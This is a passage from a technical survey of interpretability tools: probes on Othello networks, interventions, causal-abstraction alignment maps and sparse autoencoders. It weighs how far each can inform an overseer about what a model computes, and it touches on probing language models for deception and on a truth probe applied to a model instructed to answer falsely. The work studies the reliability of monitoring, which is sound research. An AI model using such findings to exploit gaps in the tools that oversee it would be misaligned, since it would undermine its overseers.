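The linear probe therefore first missed information that the network stored and that it had enough capacity to read, because its labels required a further comparison. Li and colleagues solved this with a stronger probe, which probably made the comparison itself. The new labels solved it without adding any capacity.

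The later result is better evidence about the network because a linear probe can do less of the computation itself. Trapping and flipping discs is a nonlinear process, so a weighted sum of the moves can't reproduce it. The probe might still score well by exploiting regularities in the moves, so the result needs a baseline. Nanda and colleagues' baseline is not much help. Their linear probe on an untrained network scored at most 37%, well below what it would get by always answering "empty", which suggests that they fitted it badly.

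Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, supplied a better one. Garg trained predictors on a summary of the moves that records who played on each square and how long ago, but never flips a disc. They were right about 80% of the time with either set of labels. Garg then measured how much of the remaining gap each probe closed:

share of the gap = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy).

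The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the baseline, so it is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99% and closed 92% of the gap. A nonlinear probe for black and white closed only 45%, but Garg trained it on fewer positions than Li and colleagues did. With their error rate of 1.7%, it would have closed more than 90%. On the same limited data, the linear probe for the relative labels did far better than the nonlinear probe for the colours, as one would expect if the network stores the relative labels and a probe has to learn to derive the colours.

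The nonlinear probe was still useful. It showed that the network contained something worth looking for when the linear probe had nearly missed it, and this prompted the search for a simpler account. Othello was also a favourable case, since the researchers knew the true board at every move and had only a few sensible ways to label it. Nanda and colleagues warn that a researcher's choice of labels can project human preconceptions onto a model. Someone who probes a language model for deception has no such short list of labels to try, and a linear probe may again fail only because the model represents different distinctions from the ones the researcher labelled.

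### Readable and used

Even a linear probe with the right labels shows only that the board state can be read from the network's activations. The network might compute the board as a by-product and not use it to choose moves. An overseer usually wants to know whether the model uses a feature, because a feature that doesn't affect a model's behaviour is a poor basis for predicting that behaviour.

A language model's activations can contain the correct answer without the model using it correctly to produce its output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model chose a wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer still picked out the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

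A similar gap appears in a version of the Othello network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games. A nonlinear probe could read its board with an error rate of 9.4% at the best layer. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a later finding by Vafa and colleagues that a network trained on such games doesn't treat the same board as the same state. It may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same position. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones led it to produce mostly invalid games. This network's predictions seem to depend partly on the sequence of moves, even if a probe can read the board well.

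### Changing the board inside the network

An intervention tests for use by changing the activation and watching the output. Li and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the network on an unfinished game and used the probe to read the board from the activation at the latest move.
2. They chose one square to change, for example E6 from white to black. Call the new board B′.
3. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation x in small steps until the probe read B′. Each step was x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where L is the probe's error with B′ as the correct answer and α sets the size of the step.
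4. They passed the changed activation to the next layer, adjusted it again, and repeated this up to the last layer. Later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the old board, so a single change may not last.
5. They compared the network's N most likely moves with the N legal moves on B′, counting illegal moves that it included and legal ones that it left out.

Over 1,000 test positions, the intervention reduced the network's average number of errors, judged against the new board, from 2.68 to 0.12. The researchers also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned the right moves for those boards from its training games, so it must have derived them from the altered activations.

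Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated adjustments with a single addition at each layer, x′ = x + αv, where v is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Changing a disc's colour this way left 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors.

An intervention can partly replace a limit on the probe's capacity because its result depends on the moves the network predicts. If a very strong probe had computed the board itself from traces of the moves, changing the activation until the probe read a different board would be unlikely to make the network predict that board's legal moves. Nanda distrusted the nonlinear probe because it might have computed the board itself, but still took Li and colleagues' interventions as very strong evidence that it had found something real.

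### What an intervention leaves open

The interventions did not show how the network stores the board. Adjusting activations through the nonlinear probe worked about as well as adding the linear directions, although the two probes suggest different accounts of the representation. If the nonlinear probe compares whose turn it is with who owns the disc, a change that gives the desired probe output can reverse the ownership, and the network then responds correctly. Only the new labels settled the disagreement between Olah and Wattenberg.

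A successful change to the network's internal board also doesn't prove that the network normally uses that board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often got all the legal moves right before the layer where the probe could read the whole board. It may use shortcuts when few squares are empty. Changing the internal board in these positions still worked, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. So the network can use the board late in the game, but may not need it for every move.

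*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a more serious problem, in which an intervention works through a pathway that is normally inactive. In a small example network with three hidden units, the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, so the output normally equals the third, which also copies the input.

With an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With an input of 3, they are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. Replacing only the first run's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the second run's adds 1 to each of the first two units, giving (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 3. This intervention combines the first unit, which has no effect on the output, with the second, which is the same for every input. It leaves the third unit, the real pathway, unchanged, but the result makes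 it seem that the network keeps the number that determines its output along (1, 1, 0).

One check is to replace the entire activation with the one from the other run. If the direction matters in normal operation, this should have an effect too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which a language model had to choose between two names. Changing one direction in a layer's output reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while replacing that layer's whole output changed it by only 8%.

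The Othello results are harder to explain by an inactive pathway, because the pathway would have to produce a whole set of legal moves for each new board. When a model only chooses between two names, a push in almost any effective direction can change its choice. The risk that an inactive pathway explains the result is greater when researchers train a powerful map specifically to make interventions succeed.

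A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because changing a single layer can miss a feature that the model does use. Nanda and colleagues had to intervene at several layers before the network's predictions changed reliably, perhaps because the network kept copies of the old board or undid the change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) therefore distinguishes reading a model's representation, which may take only one layer, from controlling it, which may take several.

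### A truth probe taken apart

A probe may combine features that a model uses with others that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for both kinds in a linear probe for truth. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to respond to each with the wrong answer, "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

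The researchers split up the probe using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of features from a learned list of 16,384. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, then by how strongly small changes in it affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

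The researchers then removed groups of 16 features from the activations. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. But the probe's own reading shifted about five times as much when they removed the probe-only features as when they removed the shared ones. How closely a feature matched the probe's direction was therefore a poor guide to whether the model used it. The direction as a whole was still relevant, since removing it entirely changed 18% of answers.

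In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 86 of the model's 710 "True" answers to "False" (12%) and 4 of its 90 "False" answers to "True" (4%). Factual accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features carry the truth signal that the probe reads, so removing them takes away evidence for "True" and biases the answers towards "False" without restoring factual correctness.

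The accuracy figures fit this explanation. They imply that 74 of the 90 changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. So at least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" were on true statements, even though fewer than half of the model's "True" answers were correct. An overseer who removed the shared features hoping to make the model honest would have made its answers less accurate.

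## Matching a network to an algorithm

The Othello interventions tested whether a network uses one stored quantity, the state of the board. Researchers sometimes make the larger claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm and stores each of the algorithm's intermediate values in its activations. Causal abstraction is a theory of what would make such a claim true. Beckers and Halpern defined it formally in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. Under this definition, an algorithm describes a network if swapping an intermediate value in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as the matching swap in the network.

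Researchers usually have to train a tool to find the part of the network that matches the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that a strong enough tool can produce a match with an algorithm that the network does not carry out. This can happen even though the result depends on what the network does after the swap, which makes the method look safer than probing.

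### A single swap

Psychologists have used a task called hierarchical equality to test abstract reasoning in children and chimpanzees. A child sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in the first pair, then those in the second, and then compares the two results.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network that works this way when each object is a 0 or a 1. The four neurons in its first layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). The first two are both 0 exactly when x₁ equals x₂, so together they hold the result of the first comparison. The other two do the same for x₃ and x₄.

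An interchange intervention runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. It copies part of the source's activation, here the first two neurons, into the base run and lets that run continue.

| Run | Input | First two neurons | Last two neurons | Are the pairs alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | no |
| Base after the swap | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | yes |

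The algorithm also gives "yes". If we change the result of the base's first comparison from "same" to "different", neither pair has matching items, so the two pairs are alike. Both original runs ended in "no", so the network could not have reached "yes" by repeating the source's answer.

Trained networks rarely keep each value in neurons of its own. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, φ, which converts an activation into an equal number of new coordinates and can be inverted without loss. They assign some of the new coordinates to each intermediate value. The swap then produces the activation

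h′ = φ⁻¹(the source's coordinates for the chosen value, the base's coordinates for everything else),

and the network continues from h′. To find φ, a method called distributed alignment search leaves the network fixed and adjusts the map by gradient descent until the network's outputs after many swaps agree with the algorithm's. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps, on held-out data, for which they agree.

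The alignment map φ is the oversight tool here, and its capacity depends on which functions it is allowed to be. The identity map leaves the neurons' activations unchanged, so it works only if each value has its own neurons. A linear map, in practice a rotation, can find values that are spread over many neurons. Geiger's group had earlier studied a network trained for hierarchical equality and found no match neuron by neuron, but found one using a rotation. Sutter and colleagues also tried nonlinear maps built from the layers of a reversible neural network.

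### Any algorithm will fit

Sutter and colleagues proved that without a limit on φ, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm that solves the same task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
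- The network is large enough to give every intermediate value a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

A simplified version with one layer and one intermediate value shows how the proof works.

1. Number the inputs, and let φ turn the activation for input i into the pair (i, i). Each input has its own activation, so this loses nothing.
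2. Assign the first coordinate to the algorithm's intermediate value. A swap from source j into base i then gives (j, i).
3. If j and i differ, no input produces this pair in an ordinary run. The designer of the map is free to choose which activation φ⁻¹ returns for it.
4. The pair identifies both inputs, so the designer can work out what the algorithm would output after the swap. Let φ⁻¹ return an activation that makes the network give this output. A whole region of activations does so, which leaves enough of them for every pair to get a different one.

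Every swap now succeeds, but the designer has run the algorithm and written its answers into the map. The network has contributed only distinct activations and a way to produce each output, so the designer has invented the match.

In this construction, the network's own ability matters only when there is no swap and the pair is (i, i). This suggests that a map could also pass the test on a network that can't do the task, though the theorem does not cover that case.

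The theorem shows only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the map as a form of extreme overfitting, since it relies on perfect information about the network and every activation. Gradient descent might never find anything like it, so they ran experiments to see what gradient descent does find.

### Networks that cannot do the task

The networks for the hierarchical equality task were small, with three layers of 16 neurons, and each object was a list of four numbers. When the networks were trained, linear maps matched them to the obvious algorithm much less well at the third layer than at the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the networks stored their comparisons. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect at all three layers, so this pattern disappeared.

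They then tried networks with random weights. The most complex map still reached more than 80% accuracy in its best run, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Every map failed on the algorithm that copies the first object and does all the comparing in a single later step, with accuracy staying near 50%. When trained on 1.28 million swaps, the nonlinear map did not get above 55% even on those same swaps, but when trained on only 1,000, it got more than 99% of them right. The map probably had too little capacity to fit the full set, so a limit on capacity did prevent a match here, though by accident.

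The second task was indirect object identification, tested on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm to randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy. They also matched it to the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, though less accurately than to the random versions.

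The clearest evidence of invention comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to follow a known algorithm. They used two algorithms that give the same output as each other for any six objects. One checks two conditions, (x₃ = x₄) and (x₁ = x₂ or x₅ = x₆), and requires both. The other checks (x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) and (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆), and requires at least one. At the layer that held the built-in values, linear maps matched the right algorithm almost perfectly and the wrong one on only about 65% or 75% of swaps, depending on which algorithm the network followed. Nonlinear maps matched both almost perfectly, so they could not be used to identify which algorithm the researchers had built in.

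### Why the swaps gave no protection

The Othello researchers trained their probes only to read the board and used interventions as a separate test. Distributed alignment search trains the map to produce successful interventions. A map with enough capacity can therefore learn to steer the network to the required output, whatever the network was computing before.

A randomly initialised network is a useful control for maps, as it is for probes. The most complex maps scored perfectly on random Pythia models, so a perfect score from such a map on a trained model is no evidence that the model implements the algorithm. The linear map's accuracy is better evidence, because it rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance.

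Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss values that a network stores nonlinearly, but if they allow nonlinear maps, they have no principled way to decide how much capacity is too much. Researchers faced the same choice in the dispute over probes. Tiago Pimentel, who supervised this work, argued in 2020 for using the strongest probe available.

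### Accuracy against complexity

One response is to report how complex a map must be to succeed. The largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested begins to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout the model's training and even before it. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and a linear map came close only at the end. Training therefore made the algorithm's intermediate value easier to find, which would not have been visible from the eight-layer map's accuracy alone.

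This is the same idea as measuring description length for a probe, and it has the same weakness. Complexity is measured in layers of one kind of reversible network, and nobody knows how many layers a genuine match should need. The small Pythia models were also harder to match after training than before, which suggests that complexity doesn't directly measure what a network has learned. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the models' activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which makes inputs harder for a map to tell apart. If so, the complexity a map needs depends partly on how well separated the activations are, whether or not the network carries out the algorithm.

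### New inputs

Another response is to require that a map work on inputs it was not trained on. This might rule out the map in the proof, which is a lookup table, but the maps in the experiments did generalise. The 100% accuracy on random language models was for sentences that were not in the training data.

However, the training and test sets shared the same names, much as the same words recur in a control task for probes. When Sutter and colleagues tested on names that were not used in training, the nonlinear map failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. It was still perfect on the trained model, where a linear map also did reasonably well. On this task, testing with new names distinguished the two models, which testing with new sentences had not done.

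The results for hierarchical equality are less encouraging. Its objects are random lists of numbers, so the test objects were new as well, and maps on random networks still exceeded 80%. Presumably the maps had themselves learned to compare the objects, which works for any objects of that kind. A map that has learned a general rule will generalise even if the network has not learned it.

Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem by asking for broader generalisation. They compare the theorem to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. They are willing to accept this conclusion about networks. They count a network as implementing an algorithm if a map gives someone reliable control over the network in the algorithm's terms, however contrived the map is.

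But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. People rarely want to explain only the behaviour they have already recorded. If a child has really learned to compare relations, the algorithm predicts that she will also succeed when arrows replace the faces on the test cards. A contrived map supports no such prediction, because nothing ensures that the network will process arrows as it processed faces. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others in which intermediate values located with linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would correctly answer unfamiliar versions of a question.

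This concession covers most of what matters for oversight. If every capable network implements every algorithm for its task, an overseer learns nothing from being told that a model implements a safe one. The useful claim is the prediction about new situations. Geiger and colleagues also write that Sutter's group could not learn the required maps even with multi-layer reversible networks. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the same kind of network learned the maps for most of the other algorithms.

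### Linear maps can invent too

Geiger and colleagues suggest that preferring linear maps may be partly justified because they are more likely to find values in the form the network itself uses. They note that small recurrent networks can store sequences in a way that no linear map captures, but they know of no such case for an intermediate value in a pretrained large language model. Together with the results from networks trained on known algorithms, this makes a reasonable case for assuming linear encoding. Sutter and colleagues themselves lean towards that assumption for indirect object identification, though they say they can't justify it formally.

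In November 2026, however, several members of the same group showed that linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a Pythia model with a billion parameters for the absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). The model does not follow this rule, but it does represent the subject's gender, and changing its activations along a different direction makes it prefer plural verbs.

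A linear map can join the two. Let g be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let s determine the verb, with "is" when s is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so s is −1 for both. Define new coordinates

p = g and q = s − 2g, so that g = p and s = q + 2p.

For "man", p is −1 and q is 1. Swapping in the value of p from "woman" changes p to +1 and leaves q at 1, so s becomes 1 + 2 = 3 and the model writes "are". Only the map connects gender to the verb, even though the swap makes gender seem to control it.

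*Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map can do this whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In the experiments, rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect, but adding a linear map on just two coordinates after the rotation produced strong matches. A random network may not be an adequate control here, because the direction that controls the verb is learned in training.

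Unlike the rule about gender, the second case is a plausible hypothesis, that Llama-3.1-8B computes whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 and none in 18 + 11 = 29, so swapping the second sum's carry value into the first should give 81. The slightly extended rotation made such swaps work on held-out sums. Checking the algorithm's predictions for ordinary sums would not have exposed a false match either, because the algorithm predicts correct answers and Llama nearly always gives them.

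The researchers found signs of a false match in two other ways. They moved activations to many points in the two dimensions the map had selected and recorded the output at each. For real agreement between subjects and verbs in number, the unaltered inputs already lay in the regions that produce the corresponding verbs. For the carry, both classes of input lay in a region where the output did not change. One direction separated the classes, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten.

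They also removed the two dimensions. Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. If Llama relied on a carry stored in those two dimensions, it should have got many more sums wrong without them. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the researchers treat this result as strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama does not use those dimensions to add.

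## Sparse dictionaries and the limits put on their encoders

Probes and alignment maps work only if researchers already know what to look for, because someone has to supply the labels or propose the algorithm. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It learns a long list of directions in activation space, called a dictionary, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction and try to name what it stands for. An overseer may find something this way that nobody thought to look for. But without labels, it is hard to tell whether a direction corresponds to anything the subject model uses.

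### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used sparse autoencoders on a small language model built at Anthropic. The model's individual neurons were hard to interpret. For example, one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. The directions overlap, but this does little harm if only a few features are active at once.

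An autoencoder processes an activation x in two steps:

1. The encoder computes a coefficient for every direction in the dictionary, fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ). This is a linear probe's score with negative values replaced by zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each direction dᵢ by its coefficient and adds up the results, x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to reduce

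‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most coefficients to zero. λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for sparsity. The directions have length 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate. A later version called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients.

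Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They mostly analyzed a dictionary with 4,096 directions.

### The argument for a weak encoder

Once a dictionary exists, stronger methods than a single linear layer can find the coefficients. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an encoder based on matching pursuit, which picks the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats these steps on the remainder.

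Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods of this kind but chose the simple encoder, partly because it took little enough compute to train on billions of activations. They were also concerned that the iterative methods might be "too strong", meaning they could recover features that the subject model cannot access. Finding the sparsest solution exactly is NP-hard, so a neural network is certainly not doing it. The simple encoder has almost the same form as one of the model's own layers and should be about as good at separating overlapping features.

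Three directions in a plane can show the difference. Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.8, 0.6), and suppose that each activation contains exactly one of the three features, at any positive strength. Matching pursuit always finds that feature. For example, the activation 2d₃ = (1.6, 1.2) has an overlap of 1.6 with d₁, 1.2 with d₂ and 2 with d₃, so the method picks d₃, and subtracting 2d₃ leaves no remainder.

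The simple encoder can't detect the third feature at all. Its score for that feature, w · x + c, must stay at or below zero whenever one of the others is active, however strong or weak. This requires w · d₁ ≤ 0, w · d₂ ≤ 0 and c ≤ 0. But d₃ equals 0.8d₁ + 0.6d₂, so

w · d₃ = 0.8(w · d₁) + 0.6(w · d₂) ≤ 0,

and the score is never positive when the third feature is active.

A single neuron in the subject model's next layer has the same limitation, which is why Bricken and colleagues wanted a tool of similar strength. But two layers can overcome it, since the function max(0, x₁ − max(0, x₁ − 4x₂/3)) is positive for the third feature and zero for the other two. Their argument is therefore stronger for a one-layer transformer than for a model with dozens of layers. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) similarly object in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*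 that a simple encoder is too restrictive when many rounds of computation produced the activations.

Large models also have room for features that no linear method could separate. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a model with a million possible concepts, of which 100 are active at a time. A nonlinear method could recover the concepts from activations with about 920 dimensions, while a linear one would need about 20,000, according to standard formulas that leave out constant factors. A typical model has about 4,096 dimensions. This calculation doesn't show whether real models use the extra room.

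### What the weak encoder costs

The amortisation gap is the difference between the coefficients a trained encoder gives in one pass and the best ones a method could find by working on each input separately. O'Neill and colleagues proved that this gap can't be zero for an encoder with one linear layer and a threshold if two or more features can be active at once, even when exact recovery is possible.

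To measure the gap, they made artificial 8-dimensional activations from 16 known features, with 3 active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between its coefficients and the true ones. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the simple encoder, and optimising the coefficients separately for each input did better still. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, the hidden layer gave only a slight advantage, but full sparse coding, which optimises both the dictionary and the coefficients, scored over 10% higher than the rest.

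O'Neill and colleagues then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 directions on activations from GPT-2 Small. One had the simple encoder, another had an encoder with a hidden layer, and the third used iterative sparse coding. They took 500 random features from each and had GPT-4o write an explanation of each feature from the texts that activated it most. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which new texts would activate the feature. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the other two. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained the iterative method poorly.

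They conclude that interpretable features don't require simple encoders. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Bricken and colleagues, whose concern was whether the subject model can access the features. An encoder with a hidden layer can combine facts that the model stores but never combines, and the resulting feature may be very easy to describe.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried a compromise, described in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. They took a dictionary trained with a simple encoder, discarded the encoder, and used an iterative method to find the coefficients for each input. The team shared Anthropic's concern, but considered this method much less vulnerable to it because a weak encoder had shaped the dictionary. They replaced the subject model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. At a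 given level of sparsity, the iterative method generally did significantly better than the original encoder. It did very badly with a random dictionary, so the learned directions mattered.

For the example feature the team plotted, the two methods agreed closely when the feature was strongly active, but their weak coefficients were barely correlated. The team could not say whether the weak coefficients were noise or real signals that the methods handled differently. Overseers should therefore be cautious about findings that rest on weakly active features.

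### Whether stronger encoders closed the gap

By 2026, stronger encoders had closed much of the gap in reconstruction, but the results on finding the right features were mixed.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested compressed dictionaries on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Replacing the trained encoder with an iterative method, while keeping the dictionary fixed, recovered most of the performance lost to compression. The iterative method processed about 13,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.8 million for the simple encoder, so it suits offline analysis but is slow for continuous monitoring.

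However, better reconstruction can come from invented features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known, and varied how much the features interfered with one another. As interference grew, most autoencoders reconstructed the activations less well. Those with matching-pursuit encoders reconstructed them better, but their features matched the true ones less closely because the encoders used their extra capacity to fit the overlaps between features. This is good evidence for caution about strong encoders, although Bricken and colleagues described a different failure. They feared that a strong method would find real features that the model itself could not access, whereas these encoders fitted noise.

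*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports similar results for this type of encoder on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. Matching pursuit improved reconstruction but gave worse results than simple encoders when researchers classified text using a few of the features.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested autoencoders on new combinations of familiar features and traced the problem to the dictionary. An iterative method recovered the features almost perfectly when it had the true dictionary, but it fell short with the autoencoder's dictionary because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, an iterative method with a learned dictionary did better than TopK autoencoders on all eight classification datasets. Strengthening the encoder may therefore help only if the dictionary is good, and learning a good dictionary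 remains difficult when there are many features.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Sparse autoencoders can produce misleading findings even with a simple encoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, and the metrics did not distinguish the two. Alignment maps with enough capacity had failed a similar test by matching algorithms to random networks.

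For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 features and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explain them. The model then used each explanation to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones where the feature was active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. A control in which each word's input vector was new random noise every time scored near chance.

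The control result may arise because a random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time. An autoencoder can then find a direction for that word, and "active on the word *table*" is an easy feature to explain and check. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. They found that features became less tied to single words in the later layers of trained models, but not in those of random networks.

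The features from random networks do describe the activations, but they are not evidence of concepts that the model learned in training. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may find much more in trained models than in random ones. Their result shows only that the usual average scores don't measure any such difference.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the tool instead of the subject model. They fixed the dictionary or the encoder at random values in some autoencoders, and in others let each direction move only a limited distance from a random start. On real language models, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying text from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits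 to the model's knowledge.

In the version with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to its start, which is far more than chance would give in a space with thousands of dimensions. Success with this version therefore doesn't show that learned directions are irrelevant.

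The researchers got clearer evidence from artificial data. They built activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The other dictionary entries helped to reconstruct the activations without matching the features that had produced them. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well even when it contains false features and misses real ones.

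### Replacement layers that compute differently

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it can replace the layer and show which features produce which others. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) found that transcoders were at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as autoencoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, a transcoder that predicts the right outputs may compute them differently from the layer it replaces.

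Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example in which the correct mechanism is known. The layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two units per number:

|xᵢ| = max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ).

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a new feature that responds specifically to p and outputs p, although the layer treats p like any other input.

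With convenient numbers, the new feature's output is

max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) × (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …).

For p, the sum is 3, so the feature outputs p exactly. It is inactive on most other inputs because their first three numbers rarely add up to more than 2. But if x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the feature outputs 0.9 in all three places. The correct output is (0.9, 1, 1), because the real layer takes the absolute value of each number separately. Someone who relied on the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the three numbers interact.

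The sparsity penalty, which is meant to make the tool's findings simpler, causes this error. The correct mechanism needs three active features to process p, while the memorised mechanism needs only one. Olah found that the false feature appears only when the data contain a repeated input and training rewards sparsity. The transcoder had enough capacity to copy the layer faithfully, and it did so when no input was repeated.

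As a remedy, Olah proposes comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input, and penalising differences during training. In the toy example, this removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where superposition makes a layer's responses less clean.

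Transcoders that span several layers have more freedom to depart from the original mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model that computes logical functions, these transcoders can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations. Their behaviour still matches the model's, but the explanation omits the intermediate steps.

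### What dictionaries miss

If a dictionary contains the concepts that a model uses, a classifier built on a few of its features should be accurate and generalise well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly using activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 dictionary features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear classifier to them. They compared this classifier with methods that used the raw activations, including ordinary linear probes and small neural networks.

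The researchers tested whether adding dictionary classifiers to the available methods would help someone who picks the best method for each task on validation data. With plenty of data, this person would have chosen a dictionary classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. The researchers had expected dictionaries to help when data were scarce or one class was rare, but they found no meaningful improvement in those cases either. Dictionary classifiers also had no advantage over linear probes in a direct comparison on noisy labels.

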